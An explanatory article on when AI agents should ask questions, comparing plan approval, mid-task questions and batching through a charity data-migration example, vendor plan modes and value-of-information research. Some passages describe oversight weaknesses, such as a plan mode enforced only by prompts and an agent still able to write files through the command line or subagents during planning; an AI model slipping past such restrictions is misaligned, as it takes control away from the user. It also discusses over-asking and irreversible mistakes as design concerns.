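# When an AI agent should ask: approving a plan first, interrupting mid-task, or batching questions

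## What agents ask about, and three ways to time the question

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a job through a series of actions, such as editing files or sending messages. A person describes the job, often in a sentence or two, and the agent then has to make many small decisions that the description did not cover. A guess is good enough for some of these decisions, but the agent would do better to ask about others, and it can time its questions in three ways. It can present its full plan and wait for the person's approval before acting (plan approval), stop work at the step that raised the doubt (a mid-task question), or save up several questions and ask them together (batching).

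### How an agent works

"Agents are models using tools in a loop", Hannah Moran of the AI company Anthropic told a workshop (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model is a large language model, the kind of system that also runs chatbots. A tool is a program the model can call, for instance to fetch a web page, run code or send an email. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, describes the loop. The model writes a message to a tool, the tool's response is added to the conversation, and the model runs again. This repeats until the model writes a message that ends its turn. One pass through the loop is roughly one step.

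An agent therefore learns about its job while doing it. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* stresses that an agent needs results from its surroundings at every step to judge its progress, and says it can pause for a person at a checkpoint or when something blocks it. It also warns that errors can compound. Results from tools reveal only some of these errors. An agent can read the error message from a failed command and try something else, but it gets no such message when every command succeeds and the report it builds isn't the one the person wanted.

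Most stretches of agent work are too short for the timing of a question to matter much. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's agents, found that the median turn in its programming agent, Claude Code, lasted about 45 seconds. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops, for whatever reason. After 45 seconds, the person is probably still at the screen. But by January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, long enough that the person may well have gone to a meeting.

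### Why instructions leave gaps

Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* gives the example of asking an agent to "help plan my wedding". The agent may return a comparison of venues, a timeline and a budget, but the request doesn't include a date, guest count or spending limit. The couple either know these details so well that they forgot to write them down or haven't decided yet. OpenAI illustrates the same problem with a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files.

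*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a Scale AI study of incomplete instructions, distinguishes two conditions that both get called ambiguity. A request can have several readings that each lead to a complete answer, or it can be underspecified, meaning that it lacks something needed to do the job properly. Pu and colleagues think underspecification is common in business settings because the work is complex and users may not know which details the agent will need.

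Some gaps in an instruction appear only when a case arises that its writer didn't foresee. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models describes a business that tells the model to reply only in formal English, and a customer who then writes in French. The business may have wanted formality and not considered French speakers, or it may have wanted English whatever language the customer uses. More careful drafting might have prevented this gap, but no one can anticipate every case.

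Many gaps in instructions do no harm. Pu and colleagues took tasks that agents could already complete, deleted pieces of the instructions, and ran each shortened version several times. They call a gap outcome-critical if the agent failed every time, divergent if the results varied between runs, and benign if the agent worked out the missing piece and succeeded every time. On one set of 100 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 (a model since superseded) had solved every original at least once in three attempts. It solved 47 after the deletions, and 78 when it could also question a simulated user. The researchers chose the mix of gaps, making half of them outcome-critical, so these figures don't show how often ordinary requests have serious gaps. They do show that a missing detail can make an agent fail a task it could otherwise complete, and that asking recovers much of the loss.

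OpenAI and Anthropic want their agents to fill some gaps without asking. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects a model with underspecified instructions to supply details itself while controlling real-world side effects. Anthropic's constitution lists asking more clarifying questions than necessary on simple tasks among the habits that make Claude annoying. It also lists actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm among the things Claude should not do even on request.

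### Four kinds of missing information

By looking at how agents failed on 33 simulated office tasks, Pu and colleagues arrived at four kinds of missing information.

- Goal: the agent does not know what to produce or what counts as finished. "Write the summary" leaves open for whom, and how long.
- Input: the agent does not know which source, file or system to use. "Use the latest dataset" is no help to an agent that finds three of them.
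- Constraint: the agent knows what to do but lacks a rule or a limit. "Book a reasonable flight" needs a budget.
- Context: the agent lacks background that insiders share. "Send the report to the team" assumes that everyone knows which team, and whether it prefers email or chat.

The four kinds can overlap. Not knowing which team should get the report could also count as a gap in the goal, and Pu and colleagues left a language model to sort individual gaps. The division is still worth making because the kinds may differ in how long an answer stays useful. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) adopted the same four kinds in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* to test that. They reason that a mistaken goal affects nearly everything the agent does afterwards, while a missing input affects only the steps that use it.

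### Asking for information and asking for consent

An agent's software can stop to ask a person a clarifying question about what they want, such as which database a new project should use. It can also show a permission prompt, which requests consent to one particular action, such as deleting certain files. The software around the agent usually produces the permission prompt, because the action falls outside what the settings already allow. Qoder, a coding product, makes this distinction in its developer documentation. The user responds to a permission prompt by deciding whether to allow the operation, and to a question by giving "the actual answer".

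Consenting to an action is separate from explaining what the job is for. Someone who permits the agent to write to a folder has not told it which format the file should have, and someone who explains that the old files are out of date has not quite told it to delete them.

In practice, requests for permission and requests for information overlap. In Anthropic's guide for developers who build on Claude, both go through the same channel and halt the agent until someone replies. A permission request can also yield information, because a person who refuses can add a reason, which the agent reads and may act on. A question can also work as a safety check, because an agent waiting to hear which database you prefer isn't writing to any database. Thariq, the engineer who maintains Claude Code's question tool, changed it in 2026 because questions were unexpectedly blocking long jobs, and users objected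 to the change. In a public apology, he wrote that he had not really intended the tool as a safety gate, but that it had evolved in that direction for some users.

Asking a person to approve a plan can get their consent and also give them a chance to correct it. *Handle approvals and user input*, from the data company Snowflake, explains that its coding agent's approval request includes the text of the plan and, optionally, a further question. A person who reads "step 6: copy the customer table from the March backup" can consent to the copying and also notice that March is the wrong month.

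Anthropic's figures on why Claude Code stops on its own suggest that it asks for information more often than for approval. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%), ask for missing passwords or access (12%), and seek approval before an action (11%). Claude classified the reasons, and the largest category mixes information with approval, since a person who picks an approach both states a preference and lets the work go ahead.

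### One job, three policies

Suppose a small charity asks an agent to move its donor records to a new system. The job takes 40 steps, and the last one sends every donor a message from the new system. The instructions leave four questions open.

| Open question | Kind | When the agent can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Should the new system hold each donor's full giving history, or only current contact details? | Goal | At the start |
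| The office keeps a database and a spreadsheet of donors. Which is right where they disagree? | Input | At the start |
| How alike must two records be before the agent merges them as one person? | Constraint | Step 12, once all names and addresses share one format |
| What does the code "R2" on some old records mean? | Context | Step 25, when the agent opens the archive |

Under plan approval, the agent first looks through both lists without changing anything. It drafts the 40 steps, adds the two questions it can see, and waits. The charity's manager answers them, perhaps strikes out a step, and approves the plan. Work then runs smoothly until step 12, which is "merge duplicate records". Neither the manager nor the agent had seen the duplicates when she approved that step, so it includes no rule for borderline cases. A father and son with the same name and address could count as one donor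 or two. The agent must guess or go back to her. It faces the same choice with the code at step 25, which the plan doesn't mention.

With mid-task questions, the agent starts at once. It stops when it opens the first list, to ask the manager which list to trust, and again a little later when it lays out the fields of the new system and needs to know about the giving history. It stops at step 12 with a few real pairs of records to show her, and at step 25 with the code. She gets four interruptions, each about something concrete, and the agent never builds on a guess about any of them. If she is out when a question comes, the work waits until she returns.

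With batching, the agent would ask the two visible questions together before it starts, since delaying them gains nothing. At step 12 it makes a provisional assumption, a guess that it records and works from until the person answers. It merges records only where name, address and date of birth all match, keeps the originals, and lists the doubtful pairs. At step 25 it asks about the merging and the code together, so she hears from it twice in all. If she dislikes the merging rule, the agent must redo whatever it built on the merged records. A stricter form of batching would hold all four questions until step 25, but the agent would then do more than half the job on guesses about its purpose and its source.

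### What there is to weigh

Rework is work an agent must redo because it was based on a wrong guess. Gulati and colleagues give the example of an agent that spends 30 actions building a quarterly report before it becomes clear that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. A question at step two would have prevented the waste. Rework takes extra time and computing, but the person still ends up with what they wanted.

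Some harm cannot be undone. Suppose "R2" marks donors who have died, but the agent takes it for a mailing preference and, at step 40, sends their families a cheerful message. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) grades harm on a scale from 0 (fully reversible, such as overwriting a scratch file) through 7 (deleting rows from a live database) to 10 (irreversible damage to a whole company). Irreversible actions seem to be rare. In its study of agent use, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface could not be reversed, typically an email to a customer. At that rate, about one in three 40-step jobs would contain such an action if they were spread evenly, which they surely are not.

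A question can hold up a whole job while the agent waits for an answer. One user replied to Thariq that he had walked away from what he hoped would be an hours-long project and came back to find that Claude had asked something early on and done nothing since. How much time is lost depends on whether anyone is there to answer, and the agent often has no way to know.

Questions also take the person's attention. Pu and colleagues include both the switch away from other work and the mental load of the question itself, and add that too many questions reduce the user's confidence in the agent. The manager of the charity may need only ten seconds to explain "R2" but longer to find her place again in the grant application she was writing.

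When a person approves a plan or an action without reading it, the agent proceeds as if they had evaluated it. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The company published these numbers to argue for replacing most prompts with an automatic check, and it concedes that approval would also be high if most prompts concerned harmless commands. Still, the gap between the two figures makes it hard to treat all approvals as equally meaningful.

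An agent can mix these policies within one job, as Claude Code already does. In plan mode, where it investigates and drafts a plan but may not make changes, it tends to ask clarifying questions before it presents the plan, and a single request can hold up to four of them. The charity's manager could do something similar by answering the two early questions and approving the plan, letting the agent merge duplicates on a provisional assumption because it keeps the originals, and requiring it to stop and ask about anything that affects who receives the message at step 40.

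## The case for having the whole plan approved first

Changing a plan usually means changing a sentence. If the charity's manager reads "transfer current contact details" in the agent's plan and wants the giving history too, she adds a few words and no work is lost. At step 30, the same correction would mean rebuilding most of the new records. Saving that work is the usual argument for plan approval. Another argument, which gets less attention but may be stronger, is that a person who reads the plan can correct a mistake the agent hasn't detected.

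### From request to approval

Several makers of coding agents have built the procedure into their products as a plan mode. Users can turn it on with Shift+Tab in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor, GitHub's Copilot CLI, Snowflake's Cortex Code and xAI's Grok Build. Some agents can also initiate the switch. As of August 2026, Cortex Code proposes it and waits for the user to accept, according to Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode*. Grok Build can enter plan mode unasked when a task looks ambiguous, according to xAI's *Plan Mode*, updated in July 2026.

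The agent begins by reading and searching files and running commands that report the current state without changing anything. In the charity's case, it would open both donor lists, count the records, and check which fields the new system accepts. Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*, from March 2026, describes a typical limit in which the agent can search and read the whole project but can modify only its own plans.

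What the agent finds affects what it needs to ask. OpenAI's *plan prompt (#9975)*, an early 2026 revision of Codex's planning instructions, told the model to explore first and ask second. The model has to find out for itself anything the files can reveal. It should ask early about preferences, which no file contains, and offer two to four options with a recommended default. If the person doesn't answer, it takes the default and lists it in the plan as an assumption. The person can also invite more questions. OpenAI's *Best practices*, as of June 2026, suggests that people with only a rough idea of what they want ask Codex to interview them and challenge their assumptions. Anthropic gave much the same advice about larger features in August 2026.

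The agent then writes the plan and presents it. As of July 2026, Salesforce's *Plan Mode* lists five parts of a plan in its coding agent, Agentforce Vibes: a summary of the request, the goals, the "non-goals" that the plan won't touch, the general approach, and numbered tasks. The user asks for changes in chat until the scope is right. Other products let users edit the plan or comment on it directly. When Cursor launched its plan mode, *Introducing Plan Mode* (Jai Smith, 2025) described a file of to-dos that users could add to or cut. In Grok Build, users can comment on a single line (July 2026).

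Approval lifts the restriction and starts the work. In Cortex Code, one click on a "Build" button does both. In Claude Code, the person approving the plan also chooses how closely to supervise the work, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* (September 2026). She can approve each edit herself or turn on auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions in her place. Auto mode also encourages the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions, so the plan may be the last thing she reads before the result. By December 2026, Anthropic had made auto mode the default starting mode for interactive terminal sessions, so a user who begins there and never requests a plan may not be asked to approve one before work starts.

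### What holds the agent back

Claude Code's read-only plan mode appears to rely on prompts, rather than a software block, to keep the agent from making changes. The programmer Armin Ronacher examined its implementation in *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (December 2025). He found that entering plan mode added a short prompt telling the model to edit nothing except the plan, with a reminder later. The prompt laid out four phases: understand the request by reading code and asking questions, design an approach, check it against the request, and write up the recommendation. The plan was an ordinary text file in one of Claude Code's own folders. The editing tools remained available, and the agent apparently used one of them to write the plan. Ronacher could find nothing besides the prompts that enforced the restriction on edits.

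Ronacher had hardly used plan mode before. He usually had the agent ask him questions, answered them in a text editor, and went back and forth until he was reasonably happy with the file. After reading the implementation, he thought a user could get similar behaviour by pasting in a similar prompt, except for the final screen, where Claude Code shows the plan and waits for a decision. A user can't easily bring that up with a prompt. Ronacher treats the screen as a matter of user experience, but it's the part that makes this plan *approval*. Any agent will investigate and draft a plan if asked, but the screen reliably makes it stop until the user decides.

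The documented restrictions now look firmer. As of September 2026, Anthropic says that Claude Code blocks edits until the user approves the plan, except in sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permissions altogether. Grok Build blocks its own editing tools during planning, even if the user has set it to approve everything. But xAI warns that the agent can still write to a file through the command line, and that the block doesn't cover subagents, the helper agents that the main agent starts.

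A stricter mechanism can also fail by keeping the agent stuck in planning. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an early design in which the agent sometimes failed to leave plan mode and couldn't make any changes until a person intervened. Its builders replaced that mode with a separate planning agent that writes the plan to a file. The main agent then shows the plan to the user, who approves it or sends it back for revision.

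Plan modes differ in content as well as in strictness:

| Product | What the agent may not do while planning | What the plan contains | Advice on when to plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: Anthropic, September 2026 | Edit the user's files; a second model or the user screens most other commands | Free text, as Ronacher found in December 2025 | Skip it if one sentence could describe the change (August 2026) |
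| Cortex Code: Snowflake, August 2026 | Write files, run commands that change anything, alter a database | Findings, usually three to eight steps, ways to check the work, the most important files | Skip it for simple fixes and for clear, specific instructions |
| Agentforce Vibes: Salesforce, July 2026 | Carry out the tasks in the plan | Context, goals, non-goals, approach, numbered tasks | Use it for multi-step changes, deployments and migrations |
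| Grok Build: xAI, July 2026 | Use editing tools on anything except the plan | No fixed list of sections | Skip it for obvious bug fixes, renaming, formatting and pure research |
| Cursor: Cursor's *Plan Mode*, August 2026 | Write code | File paths, references to code, to-dos (October 2025) | Skip it for quick changes and tasks you have done many times |
| Codex: OpenAI, early 2026 | Edit project files; it may run tests | Exact files, names and edits, tests, assumptions | Use it if the task is complex, ambiguous or hard to describe (June 2026) |

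Snowflake also lists migrations among the jobs to plan first, so two of these makers would have the agent plan the charity's job before starting it.

### Why settle things at the start

Simple arithmetic explains most of the advice in the last column. Suppose that the manager needs five minutes to read the plan, and that a mistake about the goal would cost her two hours to put right later. Reading pays for itself if it catches such a mistake in more than one job in 24. If the agent is only correcting a misspelt heading, and she could undo a bad correction in a minute, five minutes of reading can't pay however often the agent gets it wrong. (The sum leaves out the time the agent spends preparing the plan, which makes small jobs look worse still.)

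Developers who work with agents describe the same trade-off. One, in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), thought it better to settle the design up front than to change code later. Another, quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), reviews the plan before the agent "goes off and does a ton of work", and mentions the cost of that work. Planning first also saves effort at review. A developer in the same study found changes much less taxing to review when he had told the agent exactly how to build them. Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, a training lesson available in August 2026, says that without a written plan, a colleague sees nothing until the code is finished, when rework is slow.

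When a run has gone wrong, Cursor recommends undoing the changes, making the plan more specific and running it again, which it says is often faster than correcting the agent midway. That works for code, which a developer can restore to an earlier state, but it wouldn't help the charity after step 40, when the messages have gone out.

The person is also most likely to be there at the start of a job. She has just written the request and still has it in mind, so a question then doesn't interrupt other work. But if the agent investigates for twenty minutes before its first question, she may well have left, like the user who wrote to Thariq about his stalled project.

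The stronger argument for approving a plan first is that the user can catch mistakes the agent doesn't know to ask about. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to buy a charger for a Surface laptop. The agent plans to look on Amazon, which is reasonable, but the user knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells the charger. The request wasn't ambiguous, so the agent had no reason to ask, but the user can correct the plan on seeing "find charger on Amazon.com". With mid-task questions or batching, the error would have come to light only if something went wrong on the way. As Anthropic describes it (September 2026), Claude Code's approval screen lets the user make such corrections by choosing to keep planning and telling the agent what to change.

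A plan can expose a wrong goal only if it states the goal, and many may not. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) examined plan files that developers had saved alongside open-source code. The plans most often contained implementation steps, the files involved, and tests. The researchers saw nothing in them that clarified requirements or explored a design, though that may have happened earlier, in conversations that nobody saved. Still, a reader of such a plan learns how the agent will do the job but has to infer what the agent thinks the job is for. Salesforce's format looks better because the charity's manager can hardly miss "non-goals: past donations" near the top of the plan.

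Seeing the steps together also helps the manager judge ones that look harmless on their own. Step 12 of the donor job merges duplicate records. Suppose step 38 deletes the old lists to save space. If the agent asked permission for each step separately, she would see a routine merge and, an hour or two later, a routine cleanup. In a plan she sees both at once, and can notice that the deletion removes the only way to undo the merge. The best fix is to postpone the deletion until next month, which she would not have thought of from either request alone.

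Some people value a plan mainly because it lets them stop watching. Developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) said that well-structured plans allowed agents to run for days without interruption, and one said that a tight enough plan let the whole job run in a single pass. Others valued planning because it made them settle how the features should work before any code existed. These people chose to plan, probably on jobs that suited it, so we can't tell from their reports how the same jobs would have gone without a plan. Smith's claim that planning "significantly" improved the code Cursor generated comes from the company selling the feature and has no figures to support it. An unwatched run also depends on the agent keeping to the plan, which *From Plan to Action* (2026) tests with coding agents under eight conditions, including one with no plan.

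### Writing the plan together

In most plan modes, the agent drafts a plan for the person to accept or correct. Some research systems instead use co-planning, in which the person is involved earlier and writes the plan with the agent.

Magentic-UI, the source of the charger example, is a Microsoft research prototype for work with websites, files and code. If a request is unclear, its lead agent first asks a specific question. It then drafts a list of steps in plain language. The user can edit the list on the screen or send a message about it, and the agent does nothing further until she accepts. Mozannar and colleagues note that a plan written as a computer program could express more but would be harder for users to understand. They hypothesize that co-planning clears up ambiguity, brings in what the user already knows, uses her planning skill where it exceeds the agent's, and lets her watch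 less closely once the work starts.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports on twelve people using the prototype, all employees of a large technology firm who knew about agents but hadn't used this one. In a one-hour session, they watched a demonstration and then ran three tasks at once while thinking aloud. The researchers designed the tasks so that the agent would sometimes make errors and often need human help. They checked each result by hand and adjusted the standard of correctness where a participant had changed the task. The study was meant to examine how people verify an agent's work, and it is less suited to showing whether joint planning improves results. Because the tasks ran in parallel, it also shows that a person starting one task may be in the middle of two others.

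*Cocoa* (Feng, August and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for scientists that puts the plan in an ordinary working document, where the scientist and the agent write the steps, decide who will do each one, and record progress. They can alternate between planning and carrying out steps. According to Mozannar and colleagues, Cocoa lets either party take a step, but its agent, unlike Magentic-UI's, can't hand work back to the person unexpectedly or draw up a new plan outside the planning phase.

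If the charity's manager can assign steps as well as approve or reject the plan, she could let the agent merge the obvious duplicates at step 12 and review the doubtful pairs herself. Then nobody has to write a rule that covers every father and son at one address.

The other author can also be an AI model. Some developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* had several agents work on a plan and used their disagreements to find weak assumptions. A developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* sends tricky specifications to a second model and pastes back whatever seems useful. A second model can find gaps in the reasoning, but it has no more information than the first about what the manager wants.

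### What the agent can find out first

Nobody knows everything about a task at the start, which makes it hard to approve the whole plan then. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* said that underspecified plans led agents to misinterpret goals and overlook constraints, and one admitted that they "don't always know in advance" how much guidance an agent will need. A vague step is arguably worse than a missing one, because a step like "merge duplicate records" looks settled to everyone who reads it.

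Defenders of plan approval can reply that the agent should investigate until few surprises remain. OpenAI's planning prompt takes this furthest by requiring a plan to be "decision complete", meaning that whoever carries it out has no decisions left to make. The donor job shows how close an agent could get to that.

The agent has to ask whether the new system should hold the full giving history, because that is a matter of preference and more reading won't settle it. For the two conflicting lists, investigating first makes the question much better. Instead of asking which list is right, the agent might report that they disagree about 212 donors, that the spreadsheet has the newer entry for 190 of them, and that it proposes to use the newer entry in each case. The manager can answer that in a few seconds.

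The agent first saw the code "R2" at step 25 because it hadn't opened the archive until then, though the archive was available from the start. An agent that reads the archive while planning will see the unexplained code and add a question about it to the other two. The reply fully answers the objection on this point, because the manager explains that "R2" marks donors who have died, and the agent leaves them out of step 40 before she approves the plan.

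Duplicates are harder, because the agent can't see them properly until all the names and addresses share one format, and reformatting them is part of the job. Even under Cortex Code's rules, it could get partway there with a read-only database query that ignores spacing and capitals. Codex's instructions from early 2026 also permit trial runs that don't change the project's own files. Either way, the agent could show the manager the father and son before she approves the plan. But by then it would have worked through much of the first eleven steps just to plan them, while she waited.

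Long investigations also have a technical drawback. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and Anthropic warns that performance degrades as that space fills up (August 2026). Whatever the agent reads while planning takes up room that the work will need. Claude Code has an optional setting that clears the planning material when the person approves the plan, and Anthropic also suggests giving a finished specification to a fresh session. The agent then has more room to work but starts with only what the plan contains, so it loses anything it noticed while investigating and didn't write down.

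Some problems don't appear until the agent acts. For example, the new system may cut off long notes when it imports them, and the agent will learn this only when the first real records go in. Circumstances also change after the agent writes the plan. Salesforce cautions that a plan refers to the current project and may need adjusting if someone makes changes before the work begins (July 2026). A charity will keep receiving donations and changes of address in the time it takes its manager to read the plan.

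A good plan can allow for some of this by including a rule for doubtful cases or naming a step at which the agent must check with her. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* provides a planning document much like one that, according to the company, Codex used to work for more than seven hours from a single prompt. That is some evidence that a plan can support a long task, though the agent could have made many wrong guesses in that time. Rules and checkpoints also help only with gaps that somebody foresaw. Mozannar and colleagues expect benefits from planning together, but they still let their agent interrupt its work to ask about a substitute when the product it meant to buy is unavailable.

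## The case for asking when an unclear step is reached

At step 12 of the donor job, the agent can show the charity's manager two records for a Robert Hale of 14 Mill Lane, one born in 1951 and the other in 1983, and she can tell immediately that they are father and son. Before the job started, the agent could only have asked her how similar two records must be to merge them. She would have had to imagine the cases, and might easily have given a rule that merged the two Hales' records.

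By step 12, the agent also knows how much the question matters. It may have found three doubtful pairs, three hundred, or none, in which case it doesn't need to ask. An agent that tries to rule out every surprise in the plan has to ask about choices that may never come up. Suppose ten things could go wrong when the new system imports the records, each with a one-in-ten chance of happening and each requiring a decision from the manager. Settling them all in advance takes ten questions, while asking only about the ones that happen takes one on average.

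A mid-task question is concrete, draws on everything the agent has learned so far, and concerns a step the agent has reached. These advantages depend on the agent noticing when it has reached a choice. It must also judge whether the choice is worth a question, because an agent that stopped at every small doubt would be too annoying to use.

### What an answer is worth

When an agent reaches an unclear step, it can ask, look for the answer itself, or go ahead on its best guess. To choose, it needs to estimate how likely its guess is to be wrong and how bad the consequences would be if it were. Decision theorists combine these estimates in the value of information, which is how much better a result the agent can expect if it gets the answer before choosing.

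Ronald Howard set out information value theory in 1966 with the example of a construction company bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. The company should pay no more to learn the lowest rival bid beforehand than that knowledge would add to its expected profit. By the same reasoning, an agent should ask a question when the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the burden of getting it.

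Suppose an agent is 70% sure which of two files the user means, and working on the wrong one would waste 20 minutes. Guessing would waste an average of 0.3 × 20 = 6 minutes, which a correct answer from the user would save. The agent should ask if asking would take less than 6 minutes in total, counting the time the user takes to reply, the time the agent sits idle, and the time the user loses to the interruption.

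Now suppose the agent can spend a minute checking when each file last changed, which leaves it 95% sure of one of them (not necessarily the one it first favoured). The expected loss from guessing falls to 0.05 × 20 = 1 minute, so an answer would now save only 1 minute on average. Checking and then guessing loses 2 minutes on average, one for the check and one for the remaining risk. The agent should therefore check and guess if asking would lose more than 2 minutes, and ask straight away if it would lose less. But this counts a minute of the agent's time as equal to a minute of the person's. Most people would value the agent's minute much less, which favours checking first.

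The 6-minute figure also depends on the person being right. If she would name the wrong file one time in ten, the agent still expects to lose 2 minutes after asking, so her answer is worth 4 minutes. If she would be wrong three times in ten, her answer is worth nothing, because the agent's own guess is already that good. According to lecture notes for the University of Illinois' *ECE 307*, a course on engineering decisions, information is never worth less than zero or more than perfect information would be, leaving aside the time or effort of getting it. It's worth exactly zero if the decision would be the same regardless, so even an uncertain agent should act without asking if no reply would change what it does.

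Asking can still be worthwhile when the agent is highly confident. Suppose it is 95% sure that the code "R2" marks a mailing preference, as confident as it was about the file after the check. If the manager would give 40 hours of work to avoid sending a cheerful message to families whose relatives have died, her answer is worth 0.05 × 40 = 2 hours.

### Thresholds for acting, asking and doing nothing

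A designer can apply this rule by setting fixed confidence levels at which a program acts, asks or does nothing. Horvitz did this in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) for LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that worked alongside a user's email. When the user opened a message, LookOut used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages to estimate the probability that she would want to see her calendar or make an appointment. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked her, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for her to check.

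Write *p* for the probability that the user has the goal *G*. The expected utility of an action *A* is then

$$p\,u(A,G) + (1-p)\,u(A,\neg G)$$

where $u(A,G)$ is the value of acting when she has the goal and $u(A,\neg G)$ the value of acting when she doesn't. The same formula, with other values, covers asking and doing nothing. On a graph with *p* along the bottom, each option is a straight line, and the program should choose whichever line is highest at its current estimate. Acting without being asked is usually worst when the user doesn't want the service, and best when she does. Asking is a little worse than acting if she wants it, because it adds a step, but usually much better if she doesn't. It therefore tends to win in the middle, and the points where its line crosses the other two are the thresholds.

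The duplicates at step 12 fit this scheme well if *p* is the probability that two records describe the same person. Here are some illustrative values:

| | They are one person | They are two people |
|---|---|---|
| Merge the records | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask the manager | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Leave them separate | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Merging two people's records is the worst outcome because it mixes up their gifts, while an unmerged duplicate only means that someone gets two letters. Asking leads to the right result either way, but carries a penalty of 0.1. With these values, the agent should leave the records separate if *p* is below 25%, merge them if it is above 90%, and ask in between. If the manager is busy and the penalty rises to 0.2, the agent should ask only between 50% and 80%. Once the penalty exceeds about 0.29, the agent should never ask, and should instead merge the pairs above 71% and leave the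 rest separate.

Horvitz points out that the other values also depend on the person's situation. Unwanted help does more harm when she is deep in another task, so the program needs more confidence to act. If she is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the program can act with less confidence. He also saw that nobody has to do the arithmetic for every decision. LookOut's users could set the two thresholds directly, and their choices implied a set of values.

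LookOut could also do less when it was unsure, an option agent designers could copy. When it couldn't work out the day and time of a meeting, it showed the user the most likely week instead of inventing an appointment. At step 12, the agent could similarly mark two records as possible duplicates without merging them. This would be more useful than leaving them unmarked and much less risky than merging them.

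### A test with language models

LookOut needed only one probability, for one kind of service, but an agent built on a language model may have several possible questions about several things the user might mean. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had models estimate the value of asking each one.

The model first gives a probability to each thing the user might want. From these beliefs, *b*, the method finds the best action available now and its expected utility, *V(b)*. It then takes a candidate question *q*. The model predicts how likely each answer *y* is, and revises its beliefs as if it had received that answer. The value of the question is the average utility of the best action after an answer, minus the utility of acting now:

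$$\mathrm{VoI}(q)=\sum_{y} p(y)\,V(b_y)-V(b)$$

The agent subtracts a fixed penalty from each question's value and asks the one with the highest result. It repeats this until no question's value exceeds the penalty, and then acts. To keep the calculation manageable, the researchers allowed only yes/no and multiple-choice questions and had the agent look just one question ahead. It can therefore skip a question that is useful only together with another one.

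They tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both since superseded, on four tasks. In the first, the agent had to identify an animal from a list of 100, and in the second, it had to diagnose one of 15 diseases, starting from real conversations between doctors and patients. A correct animal scored 1 and a correct diagnosis scored 10. In the third, the agent predicted which of three flights a user would prefer, given five of their earlier choices, and in the fourth, it bought products in a simulated web shop after the researchers removed details such as size and colour from the request. They compared it with agents that asked nothing, asked a fixed number of questions, decided for themselves when they had asked enough, or asked until their confidence passed a threshold.

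In the flight task with GPT-4.1, an agent using the method asked 1.5 questions on average and did as well as one that always asked four. Across all the tests, Dong and colleagues report that the method matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Its largest lead was with Gemini, on the combined score for the animal and disease guessing tasks. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, it scored 5.01 against 3.65. But another table in the paper, apparently for the same test, shows a lead of only about 0.26, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

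In the same tasks, the method did worse than the alternatives when the penalty for each question was high. At a penalty of 0.10 per question, it scored 1.38 and the best alternative scored 2.28. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. An agent that estimated the value of its questions correctly shouldn't do worse on average than one that never asks, because it can choose not to ask. The result suggests that Gemini overestimated how much the answers would help. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases.

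They argue that the method's main advantage over a confidence threshold is that it adjusts to the stakes. In one diagnosis, an agent with a 90% threshold stopped after nine questions and named the wrong disease, while their agent asked thirteen and got it right. In an animal game, their agent stopped after eight questions, when it was only 55% sure but correct, while the threshold agent asked seventeen. The averages only partly support this argument. In the animal game, Gemini asked far fewer questions with the new method (4.2 with the cost setting at 0.05) than with the 90% threshold (11.3), but GPT-4.1 asked more (11.5 against 8.5).

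The tests were also simpler than most jobs people give agents. The researchers supplied the possible actions and questions, and every question carried the same penalty. Each task ended in a single choice, with no later steps to redo if it was wrong. An agent at step 12 of 40 would have to estimate how much of the remaining work depends on the answer, and how much a question would disrupt the manager's work on a grant application. An error in either estimate would affect its decision whether to ask.

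### When a mistake can't be put right

Sometimes an agent cannot estimate how bad a mistake would be. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study how often such an agent has to ask if some mistakes are catastrophic, which they define as causing any kind of irreparable harm.

At each step, their agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Every action carries some chance of catastrophe, but the agent never finds out what that chance was. To get through the whole job safely, it has to get through every step, so the chances multiply. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 of them. Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with the mentor instead of with perfection. The agent's regret after *T* steps is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout, minus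 the agent's:

$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t^{m}-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t$$

where $\mu_t^{m}$ and $\mu_t$ are their chances of getting through step *t*.

Asking can't help much unless an answer about one situation carries over to others. The paper therefore assumes that if the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar situation, it will be nearly as safe as if it did what the mentor would do now, with a loss of safety at most proportional to how different the two situations are. The paper calls this assumption local generalization.

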